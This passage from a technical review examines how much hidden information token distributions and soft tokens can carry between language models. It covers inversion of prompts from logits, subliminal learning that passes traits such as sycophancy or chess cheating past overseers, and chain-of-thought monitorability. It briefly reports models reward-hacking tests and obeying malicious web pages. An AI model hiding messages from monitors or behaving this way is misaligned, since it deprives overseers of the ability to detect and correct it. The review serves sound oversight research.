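Yang and colleagues suspected that natural language has a far higher rank than their models could represent, because predictions depend on context in many subtle ways. After "north", for example, "korea" is likely in a news report on world politics but not in a textbook on American history. To get around this limit, they averaged several softmax distributions, which improved predictions on standard tests. The log-ratio equation no longer holds for such a model, but most current models still use a single softmax.

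A result in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) suggests that limited width isn't the main reason the Pythia models' predictions differ from the next-token counts in their training data. Izzo took about 84,000 strings from that data and counted which tokens followed each one. A matrix of rank 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, fitted those counts far better than any of the trained models did. Izzo warns, however, that a rank sufficient for 84,000 strings may be too low for the roughly 300 billion predictions the models made in training.

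For messages, it matters more which part of the distribution the bottleneck restricts, and it barely restricts the most likely tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token any required probability, however large the vocabulary. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends this to the top m tokens and finds that even a random output matrix allows accurate probabilities for fairly large m. The bottleneck therefore probably doesn't prevent a model from producing the 3.5 × 10¹¹ lists counted above.

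Further down the ranking, the restriction is severe. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas et al., 2026) counts the orders in which a model can rank its vocabulary. With 7 tokens and 3 dimensions, only 352 of the 5,040 orders can occur. With 32,000 tokens and 400 dimensions, 4.4 × 10²⁶⁰⁸ of about 10¹³⁰²⁷¹ can. A complete ranking from the larger model can therefore carry at most about 8,666 bits, compared with 433,000 if every order could occur. That is still about 500 times as much as one sampled token carries.

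A simulated model with 10,000 tokens and 100 dimensions could usually rank up to about 9 randomly chosen tokens at the top in a random order, but could rarely do so for more than 16. The order of the lower-ranked tokens also identifies the model. Finlayson and colleagues took 100 full rankings from Pythia 70M, then trained the model for one more step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. The updated model could not produce any of the 100 rankings.

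These limits describe what the output layer permits. The rest of the network may never produce the required hidden states, and training may fail to find them. Godey and Artzi trained a model on an artificial language in which each sequence repeats one symbol. Two dimensions are enough to represent this language, and their model had 576. With 131,072 symbols, it still didn't learn the pattern properly at any learning rate they tried. They attribute this to the output layer, which blocks 95 to 99% of the training signal's magnitude from reaching earlier layers in the language models they measured.

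### Low rank across longer messages

Multiplying the limit for one position by the number of positions in a message assumes that each position can carry new information. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They built a larger matrix with one row for each prompt and columns for the model's next-token logits after many different continuations of the prompt. The softmax bottleneck doesn't imply that this matrix has low rank, because each continuation adds its own set of columns.

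The matrices nevertheless had low approximate rank, as measured by how quickly their singular values decrease. Each singular value gives the size of one independent pattern in the matrix. In OLMo-7b, the i-th value was roughly proportional to i to the power −0.54. If the exponent is below −0.5, a fixed number of patterns can keep the average error below a chosen level, no matter how many prompts and continuations the matrix covers. An untrained OLMo-1b had an exponent of −0.37, so training creates the structure. The main experiments used only the 50 most likely tokens after each continuation, but 50 random tokens gave similar results.

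The researchers also used this structure to generate text. They expressed a prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows for other prompts, including scrambled nonsense, then ran the model only on those other prompts and combined the logits with the same weights. The output was closer to the model's normal predictions for the original prompt than the outputs of several baselines, including an earlier training checkpoint.

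If one modest set of numbers per prompt approximately determines the predictions after every continuation, then the distributions at successive positions contain much of the same information about the prompt, and a 400-position message wouldn't give 400 independent readings of it. These experiments used text continuations, so they don't show whether the pattern holds after soft tokens.

The approximation is also rough. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) reports that the average error in the logits of another OLMo model fell in proportion to the rank raised to the power −0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank about 1,000 times higher. A low-rank summary can therefore predict ordinary text fairly well and still miss small differences that a receiver could in principle detect.

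### Truncation, rounding and noise

Truncating the distribution to k tokens leaves k − 1 independent log-ratios. J-Comm keeps at most ten tokens, so each position gives at most nine numbers, far too few to determine a hidden state with thousands of coordinates. It also adjusts the probabilities before sending them, so a recipient would have to undo the adjustment to recover the original values. The choice of tokens adds some information, since every omitted token must have been less likely than those kept.

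*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, a 2026 paper on output layers, indicates how freely the sender can choose that set of tokens. An output layer with random weights can represent a distribution over any set of k tokens, even with small errors in the hidden state, if its width exceeds 2k by a factor that grows with log(V/k), where V is the vocabulary size. A wide model easily meets this condition for lists of ten tokens.

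The effect of **rounding** depends on the number format. Rounding to a fixed number of decimal places mostly loses information in the tail. In the example, the third probability rounds to 0.035, so the second coordinate must be between −2.02 and −1.99. If the coordinate were −6, the probability would be 0.0007, which rounds to 0.001, and the rounded value would only place the coordinate between −6.3 and −5.2. Below about −6.3, the program would print 0.000.

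Floating-point formats space small numbers more closely than large ones. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for language models, neighbouring values are 0.0039 apart between 0.5 and 1, and 0.00006 apart around 0.01. A list of weights in this format therefore preserves the log-ratio of a tail token about as precisely as that of the second most likely token.

The program loses more precision when it adds the embeddings. If it keeps a running total in bfloat16, any contribution smaller than about 0.2% of the total is lost to rounding. For example, adding 0.001 to 1 gives 1, even if the addition is repeated a thousand times. Programs often avoid this by keeping the total in 32 bits and rounding once at the end, so many small contributions can still add up.

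Even in a 16-bit running total, a token's contribution is lost completely only if it rounds away in every coordinate. Suppose the top token has a weight of 0.9 and a tail token has a weight of 0.001, and the coordinates of their embeddings are independent draws from the same bell curve. In about a quarter of the coordinates, the tail token's contribution is large enough relative to the top token's to change the total. With a weight of 0.00001, this would happen in only about seven of 2,560 coordinates. Sixteen-bit arithmetic therefore removes most of the effect of the smallest weights, but there is no sharp cutoff.

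**Noise** sets a limit even with perfect arithmetic. Claude Shannon's formula for a channel with normally distributed noise gives the capacity of each coordinate, in bits:

C = ½ log₂(1 + S/N)

Here S is the variance of the signal, N is the variance of the noise, and the coordinates are independent. Each coordinate can carry 0.5 bits when S = N and about 0.07 bits when S = N/10.

Suppose the noise is a third as long as a typical token embedding, as in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, and changes in the tail shift the soft token by 3% of an embedding's length. Then S/N is (0.03/0.333)², or 0.008, and each coordinate can carry up to 0.006 bits. Over 2,560 coordinates, that adds up to 15 bits per position, a little less than one sampled token can carry, even though the noise is about ten times as long as the signal. The formula assumes ideal coding over long messages and a signal spread evenly over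 all coordinates, so a real model would probably transmit much less.

### What the mixture vector passes on

The receiver's network usually gets the mixture vector and never sees the list. The vector can't carry more than the list it was made from, and its own size imposes a second limit. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, a 2026 paper on compressing the output of software tools, gives a formula for messages made of m vectors:

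C = m × d_eff × log₂ B

Here d_eff is the number of coordinates that can effectively vary independently, and B is the number of levels the receiver can distinguish in each coordinate. With 2,560 such coordinates and 16 levels, one vector could carry 10,240 bits. The paper notes that the usable amount also depends on how well the sender can write the vector and the receiver can read it.

A soft token can carry much less information than this if one token dominates. If "tea" has a weight of 0.9, the vector is 0.9 times the embedding of "tea" plus 0.1 times a mixture of the vocabulary's embeddings. The possible vectors form a copy of the full region at a tenth of its width. If the smallest difference the receiver can detect stays the same, each coordinate loses log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and a coordinate that had 16 levels now has fewer than two levels.

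The hidden state is also harder to recover from the vector than from the list. An untruncated soft token from a model with a shared input and output table determines the distribution, and therefore the hidden state, but only in exact arithmetic. The list gives an unlikely token's log-probability directly, while the vector contains the token's embedding multiplied by its probability. If the second coordinate of h in the example were −12 or −14, p₃ would be 0.0000017 or 0.0000002. The log-ratios in these two cases differ by 2, which is easy to read from a floating-point list, but the soft tokens differ by only about a millionth of an embedding.

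A language model can read far more than one token's worth of information from a single input vector when the vector doesn't have to be a mixture of token embeddings. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, a 2025 paper, trains one or more vectors for a given text until a language model can reproduce the text from them. The best result for one vector was 1,568 tokens, and Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors. Much of any text is predictable, so the vectors hold fewer bits than the token counts suggest, and the researchers measure capacity by how much the vectors reduce the model's prediction error. A separate optimization process chose each vector's coordinates freely, so the results don't show that a sender could fit this much information into a soft token.

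### A two-parameter law for the tail

The tail of a typical distribution has a regular shape, which might seem to leave little room for information. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted the logits from ten models with up to 3 billion parameters and found that the r-th largest is approximately

z₍ᵣ₎ ≈ μ − α log r

where μ and α depend on the context. On average, α was between 1.41 and 1.70, depending on the model. After softmax, the r-th largest probability is proportional to r to the power −α.

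The law gives an estimate of the tail's weight. With α = 1.6 and 32,000 tokens, the top ten tokens together get 82% of the probability at a temperature of 1. Temperature divides α, so at 1.75, the temperature CIPHER's high-temperature debater used on Arithmetic, the top ten would get only 18%. An overseer who saw only those ten tokens would then miss more than four-fifths of the mixture.

Sorting explains part of the pattern. Random numbers from a normal distribution also fit this kind of formula well once sorted, but with a slope of only about 0.3. In two Pythia models, the slope rose from about 0.2 to about 1.6 during training, so training produces the steep slope.

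Narashiman and colleagues also tested whether the head of a distribution predicts its tail. They kept the K largest logits exactly, fitted μ and α to them, and used the law to fill in the rest. The table shows the result's average distance from the true distribution over 39,520 contexts and four models. Total variation is the percentage of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

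| Exact logits kept | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0215 | 7.15% |
| 200 | 0.0145 | 5.18% |
| 500 | 0.0083 | 3.25% |

These errors are small compared with the whole distribution but perhaps not compared with the tail. If the law held exactly with α = 1.6, the tokens below rank 500 would have about 1.6% of the probability, so deleting them would give a total variation of about 1.6%. Some real contexts have a flatter slope and a much heavier tail, so the average loss from deletion could be larger. The paper doesn't report this average, so it's hard to tell how much the law improves on dropping the tail.

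If the law were exact, two numbers would give all the sorted tail weights, so their sizes would add almost no information to the head. But the law doesn't determine which token holds which rank, as Narashiman and colleagues acknowledge. Swapping the weights of two tail tokens changes the message without changing the curve. As the first row of the table of bit counts shows, nine named tokens with nine fixed weights can still carry 18.5 bits. For a whole vocabulary, the limit is the thousands of bits in a complete ranking.

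Rounding makes much of that ranking unusable in practice. Under the law, the gap between neighbouring logits at rank r is about α/r, or 0.0016 at rank 1,000. But bfloat16 stores logits between 8 and 16 in steps of 0.0625. Neighbouring tokens would therefore start to share stored values at about rank 26, and by rank 1,000 about 39 tokens would share each value. Rounding removes the order within such a group, but the list still shows which tokens belong to it.

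## What has been recovered from low-probability tokens

Capacity limits show only how much information the tail of a distribution could carry, but experiments on real models show that it does carry information that the top tokens don't reveal. Some researchers recover this information by training a separate network, called a decoder, to reconstruct text from the probabilities. Others train one model to imitate another's probabilities, which stores the information in the imitator's weights. A receiver in CIPHER or J-Comm can do neither, because its weights are fixed and it has to use the message in context. These results therefore don't show that such a receiver would detect the information in the tail.

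### A hidden prompt in one distribution

Many chatbots follow instructions in a prompt that users can't see. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a decoder to reconstruct a prompt from a single distribution, the model's probabilities for the first token after the prompt.

A small test on 100 Wikipedia passages had given them reason to think this might work. They replaced one word near the start of each passage with a synonym and compared Llama 2 7B's distributions for the two versions at later positions. The KL divergence between the distributions, which depends mostly on the most likely tokens, shrank towards zero with distance from the replaced word, but some bits of the stored 16-bit probabilities still differed. The probabilities of the most likely tokens had almost stopped depending on which of the two words came earlier, while those of low-probability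 tokens still depended on it. This doesn't show that the word could be recovered from those bits, since any slight disturbance would also change some of them.

The decoder is based on T5, a pretrained network that converts one sequence into another. To give it a distribution, Morris and colleagues take the logarithms of Llama 2's 32,000 probabilities, split them into 42 blocks, and use small trained networks to turn each block into one input vector. The decoder then generates a guess at the prompt. They trained it on 2.33 million instructions and tested it on held-out instructions.

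A decoder given the model's token distribution recovered 26.6% of the prompts to Llama 2 7B word for word, and 23.4% of those to the chat version. A similar decoder given the chat model's written reply instead recovered none exactly. On BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many word sequences two texts share, the first decoder scored 58.3 and the second 25.6. But Nazir and colleagues report that a later text-based decoder recovered 21.1% of the chat model's prompts and 41.0% of those to Llama 2 7B.

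The decoder probably succeeds partly because it has learned what instructions usually look like. Its exact recovery for Llama 2 7B fell to 10.5% on programming requests and 6.3% on a set of questions to an assistant, both unlike most of its training data. It also tended to get the topic right but the details wrong, for example turning a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* into one about J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. In a test on the chat model with prompts that contained personal details, it recovered 84.2% of country names but only 1.8% of surnames.

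To find out how much of the distribution the decoder needs, Morris and colleagues trained new versions of it on only the k largest probabilities and set the rest to a minimum value. They used shorter prompts and a smaller decoder, so the scores are lower throughout. Token F1 measures the overlap in individual tokens, regardless of order.

| Probabilities kept | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 17.3 |
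| 10 | 4.6 | 17.3 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 21.4 | 39.2 |
| 10,000 | 30.7 | 52.0 |
| 32,000 (all) | 38.5 | 60.1 |

The top 1,000 tokens held 98% of the probability on average, but the decoder's BLEU score fell by almost half when it had only those tokens. With ten tokens, the most that J-Comm sends at each step, the decoder did no better than with one.

Ten tokens can reveal something about a prompt. For example, a person who saw "Bogotá" at the top of a list could guess that the question concerned Colombia. The decoder's identical scores for one token and ten suggest that it was ignoring its input and producing generic instructions. The table measures what this decoder learned to extract, which is less than the probabilities contain.

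The row for 1,000 tokens shows this most clearly. Its full-vocabulary scores are the same as those the paper gives for GPT-2 Small, although the vocabulary size is Llama 2's. If the target was GPT-2 Small, whose hidden state has only 768 coordinates, the exact probabilities of 1,000 tokens would normally determine all the others. But the top 1,000 tokens differ for each prompt, so the decoder would have to solve a different set of equations each time. The full list keeps each token in the same place, which makes the information much easier to extract.

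The decoder by Nazir and colleagues, which receives only a fixed random set of log-probabilities, supports this explanation. For Llama 2 7B, the set covers about 4,200 of 32,000 tokens, so it usually omits the most probable one. The decoder still recovered 27.0% of the prompts exactly from one distribution, as many as the decoder that received all the log-probabilities.

A sample made up almost entirely of improbable tokens did as well as the full distribution, which is the best evidence that the tail carries information about the prompt. The result also shows that this information isn't specific to the tail, since a large enough set of tokens from anywhere in the list works. The top ten tokens do worse mainly because the set is too small.

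Morris and colleagues also tried keeping only the smallest k probabilities, or a random k, without retraining the decoder. Recovery was poor until nearly the whole distribution was included, and the smallest probabilities were barely more useful than random ones. A decoder trained on complete lists may fail on incomplete ones, so this test is weaker evidence than the retrained versions. The same problem affects their finding that recovery works best at a temperature of 1. Changing the temperature divides every log-ratio by the same number, which loses no information in exact arithmetic, but it gives the decoder inputs unlike those it was trained on.

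### Distributions from several steps

Nazir and colleagues then gave their decoder a series of distributions. After each step, the program added the most probable token to the text, as in greedy generation, and recorded the next distribution. The table shows the percentage of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that the decoder recovered exactly. The last row is for the text-based decoder.

| Steps in training | Steps in testing | Held-back instructions | Programming requests | Questions to an assistant |
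|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 32 | 45.4 | 56.7 | 9.9 |
| 32 | 32 | 47.0 | 59.6 | 11.9 |
| 32 | 64 | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |
| Text only | Text only | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |

The paper's headline result is a rise from 17% with text to 60% with many distributions, shown in the last two rows for programming requests. A single distribution did much worse than text on these requests, at 3.2%.

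Most of the improvement came from additional steps. A decoder trained on 16 steps went from 23.4% to 56.7% when given 32 at test time, without further training. Nazir and colleagues attribute such gains largely to echoing, meaning that a chat model often paraphrases its instructions as it answers. The later parts of a long request may not appear until late in the reply. In one example, the decoder recovered the word "afraid" from the prompt after the model had produced "fear".

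An overseer who read the reply would see the same echo, so the effect of extra steps is weak evidence about hidden information. Some words with no obvious counterpart in the reply also became recoverable, such as "felt" after the model produced "have", and the distributions probably helped recover them. Measuring how much they helped would require training the same decoder on only the top token at each of the 64 steps. The text-based system in the last row can't serve as that control because it has a different design.

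The decoder also depends heavily on the model it was trained for. Nazir and colleagues applied the Llama 2 Chat decoder to Mistral 7B, translating the distributions through the tokens that the two vocabularies share, and it reached a token F1 of 37.7 on the held-out instructions. The text-based decoder reached 61.0 on Mistral without retraining. Words mean much the same in any model's output, but the fine detail of a distribution is specific to the model that computed it. A receiver from another model family would have the same difficulty interpreting the low-probability tokens in a sender's distribution.

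Even on the original model, the decoder recovered system prompts poorly. These are the standing instructions that developers write for chatbots. Its BLEU scores on two collections of them were 7.7 and 10.8, compared with 79.4 on the held-back instructions.

### Soft labels and dark knowledge

Researchers were training networks on other networks' probabilities long before language models exchanged messages. In distillation, a network called the student learns to imitate another called the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities for all the labels, known as soft labels, rather than from only the correct label for each example, known as a hard label. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularized the method in 2015, and Hinton called the information in the small probabilities "dark knowledge".

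In one example from Hinton and his colleagues, the teacher recognises a handwritten 2 with near certainty. It gives 3 a probability of one in a million and 7 a probability of one in a billion, which shows that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. Probabilities this small have almost no effect on training, so the researchers raised the temperature. At T = 10, the 3 gets a quarter of the weight of the 2, and the 7 gets an eighth.

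Soft labels can even contain information about examples that are not in the student's training data. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) scattered points at random on a plane, gave each a random label from three classes, and trained a small teacher network until it had memorised every label. They then trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for 60% of the points. On the other 40%, the student gave the memorised label about half the time, while students trained on hard labels did so about 30% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing.

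Random labels follow no pattern, so the student can't have inferred the missing ones from the other labels alone. But soft labels also show how the teacher's outputs vary from one input to the next. With enough soft labels, only one setting of the teacher's function fits, and the student reproduces that function on every input, including those it was never given.

Behrens and Zdeborová found the same leak in a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. They trained it to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 113. They stopped training one teacher early, when it had memorised 3,830 sums but had not learned the general rule. Students trained on enough of its soft labels at a temperature of 10 correctly answered all the memorised sums that the researchers had withheld from them, but did no better than the teacher on sums it had never learned. At a temperature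 of 0.1, where soft labels are practically hard labels, a student's results no longer depended on which teacher it had.

These students needed thousands of soft labels and many passes over them. The experiments also used all the labels' probabilities together, so they don't show how the information was divided between likely and unlikely labels.

### Learning digits from meaningless outputs

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025; *Nature*, 2026) reported another kind of leak, which they named subliminal learning. They took a language model that preferred owls, had it write sequences of numbers, removed anything that wasn't a number, and fine-tuned another copy of the model on the result. The copy began to name owls as its favourite animal. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with cats and Qwen2.5-7B. The fine-tuned model named cats in 91.1% of its answers,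 compared with 2.9% for one trained on numbers from a model with no such preference.

Those students trained on sampled text. Cloud and colleagues also ran an experiment on raw outputs, with networks that classify handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, describe and repeat it:

1. A small network has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no assigned meaning.
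2. The teacher learns to classify digits. Training uses only the ten digit outputs and ignores the other three.
3. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher had. It gets images of pure noise and learns to match the teacher's probabilities over the three meaningless outputs.
4. The researchers test the student on real digits.

During training, the student never received a digit, a label or any of the teacher's digit outputs. Over 100 repetitions, it classified an average of 55.3% of the test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It learned this from only two independent numbers per noise image, because the three probabilities it received for each image add up to one.

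It works because all 13 outputs depend on the same inner layers. Let Δ be the change that learning digits made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on the three extra outputs. As Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, explains, the teacher's extra outputs initially differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, its first step changes its weights by a small multiple η of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

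Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step either moves the student in the direction the teacher went or has zero overlap with it. If the student starts from different weights, its matrix J is different, so the expression is no longer a square and the overlap can be positive or negative.

This only covers a first step from a shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora checked the rest of the training and found that 78% of steps overlapped positively with the direction that improves digit recognition, but the average cosine was only 0.0075. When they removed this component from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the three outputs just as well. The student's ability to recognize digits is therefore a by-product of how it learned to match those outputs.

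Li and colleagues confirmed that the starting weights matter in a similar network. A student with the same starting weights as its teacher reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 9.5% for a student with different ones. Accuracy rose steeply as they added meaningless outputs, then levelled off once there were between five and ten.

The experiment shows that numbers with no readable meaning can transfer a skill. It doesn't quite test the tails of a distribution, because the three outputs formed their own distribution and their probabilities weren't small. It also may not be a good model of what happens in language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the owl effect to the student learning a steering vector, one fixed vector that it adds to its internal states. Training only the constant terms in each layer is the closest equivalent in the digit network,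 and that left accuracy near 10%.

### Which tokens pass on a trait

Language models allow a more direct test, since researchers can choose which of the teacher's probabilities the student learns from. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, fine-tuned a teacher, a copy of the small model Pythia-160M, on documents that presented bears as people's favourite animal. The student, a second copy, then continued ordinary passages of text, which the researchers screened for bear-related words, and learned to match the teacher's K most probable tokens at every position.

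The student's preference for bears grew most when K was between 5 and 30. Using all 50,304 tokens produced a smaller effect. So the trait could pass to the student without the far tail, and a list of the top 30 tokens and their weights would have given an overseer all the information needed to transmit it.

It is unclear whether the overseer would have noticed. The teacher placed words related to the target animal in its top ten more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. But most of the changes in the top ten involved other words, and the animal's own tokens weren't among the 20 most frequent tokens there. When Tang and colleagues excluded 43 tokens for animal names from training, with K at 10, the transfer dropped sharply but did not disappear, so some of the preference must have passed through the weights of other tokens, though a few of those may still have been related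 to bears.

In Madl's experiments, a teacher preferred some named entity, such as a brand, whose name was a single token, and the program left that token out of the student's training. The student's probability for the token still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its previous level.

The leak occurs because similar tokens have similar rows in the unembedding matrix. Suppose the row for "tea" is (1, 0) and the row for "coffee" is (0.8, 0.6). If a student learns to raise the logit of "coffee", its hidden state moves in the direction (0.8, 0.6), and each unit of movement also adds 0.8 to the logit of "tea". Madl tested this by making the target token's row perpendicular to its neighbours' rows. This stopped the leak, but random changes of the same size did not.

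This path doesn't require shared starting weights, though transfer is far stronger with them, because separately trained models arrive at similar relations between words. That helps explain why language models and the digit network differ. Tang and colleagues compared many teacher-student pairs in which the student trained on number sequences. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any comparable control, typically by 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, 19% did, typically by 0.8 points.

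Other traits seem to depend on the network's inner layers instead. Madl trained students to imitate a sycophantic teacher but left out the words that mark agreement or correction. The students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency to agree with false statements, and four checks failed to detect it. An overseer who looks for suspicious words might detect a brand preference but would be very unlikely to detect a trait like this.

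### Skills that pass through distributions but not text

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a study of more complex traits, has the clearest comparison between distributions and text. The researchers trained a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B teacher to predict the four outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a skill that no model could already have. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. It then continued lists of words and answered general questions, and the researchers removed every digit and every word connected with the task.

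One student, which started as the same model as the teacher, learned from the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position, after the same filter. It accounted for 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to the examples. Another student learned from the sampled tokens of the same texts and accounted for none of the variation, although it learned the required format of four numbers, which the original model almost never produced. The effect was weaker with two other random networks.

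So the weights on tokens the teacher didn't write contained part of a skill that the student didn't learn from this amount of the teacher's text. The study doesn't show how far down the list the information was, because the student used all 32 together.

Text may also be able to carry such information, given more examples. Each sampled token is one draw from a distribution, and enough draws reveal the probabilities. Tang and colleagues demonstrated this by counting how often each number came first in a biased teacher's number sequences, then making new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new sequences retained 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models.

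Dubiński and colleagues transferred other complex traits, using both top-32 token distributions and sampled numbers. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on this teacher's top-32 distributions over 90,000 number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with a man's name or no name. The researchers also transferred this habit through sampled numbers alone, but they used 4.5 million sequences and a different kind of teacher. In another experiment, a student trained on the top-32 distributions of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%.

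The ability to count letters transferred much more easily through ordinary text. A student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it was trained on 11,000 of a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The original model could already count letters to some extent, so the training may have needed only to strengthen an existing ability.

### What a receiver could use in context

In all these cases of subliminal learning, the student's weights changed over many updates, each of which contributed very little. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured this for language models trained on sampled numbers. They scored each sequence by how much more probable it was under the teacher's biased instructions than under neutral ones. The score barely predicted the effect of training on that sequence alone (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27). Over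 200 updates, a group's average score correlated with the student's change at 0.77 to 0.85. Some of the increase is expected because averages are less noisy than single sequences, but the pattern is also consistent with a weak signal that becomes detectable only as it accumulates, which it cannot do when a receiver reads just one message.

There is some evidence that an apparently meaningless token can influence a model in context. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zur and colleagues found that raising a model's probability for "owl" also raises its probability for "087", and that putting "087" in a prompt can make the model favour owls. In that prompt "087" was an ordinary token, and nobody seems to have tested whether a soft token with 2% of its weight on "087" has any such effect.

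The closest thing to a test with distributions is a baseline in *Language Model Inversion*. Morris and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of the 100 most probable tokens with their scores, adjusted to remove very common words, and three worked examples, then asked it to guess the prompt. GPT-4 recovered no prompts exactly, and its BLEU score for Llama 2 Chat was 6.1. Their trained decoder scored only 8.0 with 100 tokens, on an easier set of shorter prompts, so the length of the list may have limited GPT-4's score more than its lack of training for the task did. The test used text rather than mixtures and left out all tokens below the top 100.

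Another of their experiments used something closer in form to a soft token. They projected the distribution down to the decoder's input width, much as averaging embeddings does, instead of cutting it into 42 blocks. The BLEU score fell from 38.5 to 4.1, below the score for a single probability. The narrow vector isn't necessarily the problem, because Nazir and colleagues also compress the distribution. But their method compresses the logarithms of the probabilities, whereas improbable tokens contribute almost nothing to a soft token.

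No published study shows a receiver with fixed weights using the tail of a mixture in context. Language models that haven't been trained on mixtures mostly follow the top token, so they are unlikely to use the tail. Models trained with soft tokens are more likely to use it, because training adjusts the receiver over many messages and could teach it to decode the sender's tail. But SofT-GRPO keeps at most five tokens in each mixture and Multiplex Thinking typically keeps three, so their mixtures have almost no tail to decode.

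## The dispute over partly readable messages between models

People disagree about whether anyone needs to read what models send each other, and about how well text reflects what the models are doing. Few dispute that text is easier to oversee than vectors.

### Whether anyone needs to read the intermediate messages

Pham and colleagues argue that natural language is neither necessary nor optimal for communication between models. They say people need to understand the final answer but not necessarily the debate that led to it, and anyone curious about the debate can look up the nearest tokens. Liu takes a similar view and recommends latent messages between closely linked agents, such as a planner and an executor, when speed matters and the user doesn't need to see the messages. Liu recommends text for final answers and justifications because people have to check them.

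Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, take almost the opposite view of which text matters. They point out that training usually rewards a reasoning model for its final output, which puts much more pressure on the output to look good than on the chain of thought. The chain of thought may therefore contain things that the model has learned to leave out of its answers. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" before obeying a malicious web page. An overseer who read only the final answers could miss this behavior.

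These examples come from single models' reasoning. Messages between agents are in a similar position if training rewards only the team's final result, but not if a developer also rewards the messages for sounding helpful. Pham and colleagues suggest looking up the nearest tokens as a fallback, but this doesn't always work, since some of their high-temperature messages came out as strings of backticks.

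### Why text might reveal a model's plans

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect useful information in a chain of thought. The first is that hard tasks require models to write out some of their reasoning. In a transformer, results from the upper layers can reach the lower layers at later positions only through the tokens the model has written, so a long enough calculation has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. The second is that models tend to write out their plans even when they don't have to. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak adds that models often fail to keep something out of their reasoning even when told to.

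Soft tokens weaken the first reason. The calculation still has to pass through a set of token weights that an overseer can list, but it no longer has to rely on the tokens with the highest weights.

The main objection to relying on written reasoning is that it's often unfaithful, meaning it leaves out something that affected the answer. Korbak replies that researchers have tested this too often on questions that models can answer without a chain of thought, where the written reasoning may play no part in producing the answer. Korbak says models' written reasoning is often quite faithful on harder tasks. That doesn't help with harmful actions that take little reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues concede that a chain of thought can look harmless while the harmful reasoning takes place inside the network.

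They also call the opportunity fragile. More reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift away from normal English, and rewarding models for reasoning that looks good could make that reasoning less honest. New architectures might let models reason without words.

### The case for latent reasoning

Some forum writers use this fragility as an argument for latent reasoning. They argue that if written reasoning will become unreliable anyway, overseers shouldn't depend on it. The same network weights produce a model's reasoning and its answers, so training the answers to sound good can also change the reasoning. Latent vectors look nothing like answers, so this kind of training might affect them less. A single vector that holds a whole thought might also be easier to decode than a long passage of distorted text. One writer who set out this case in detail thought it was probably wrong.

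A commenter in the online discussion *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* considers a different argument, that reasoning in vectors could make networks easier to understand by allowing them to be smaller. If the work of understanding a network grows with the square of its size, a network half as large would take a quarter of the work. The commenter calls this "pretty speculative".

Researchers have had some success in decoding latent reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe, for example, recovered intermediate results from maths problems. But models that reason in text also have internal vectors, so an overseer with a good decoder could read both their vectors and their text. Latent reasoning would make oversight easier only if its vectors were so much easier to decode that they made up for the lost text, and nobody seems to have shown this.

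### Soft tokens as a compromise

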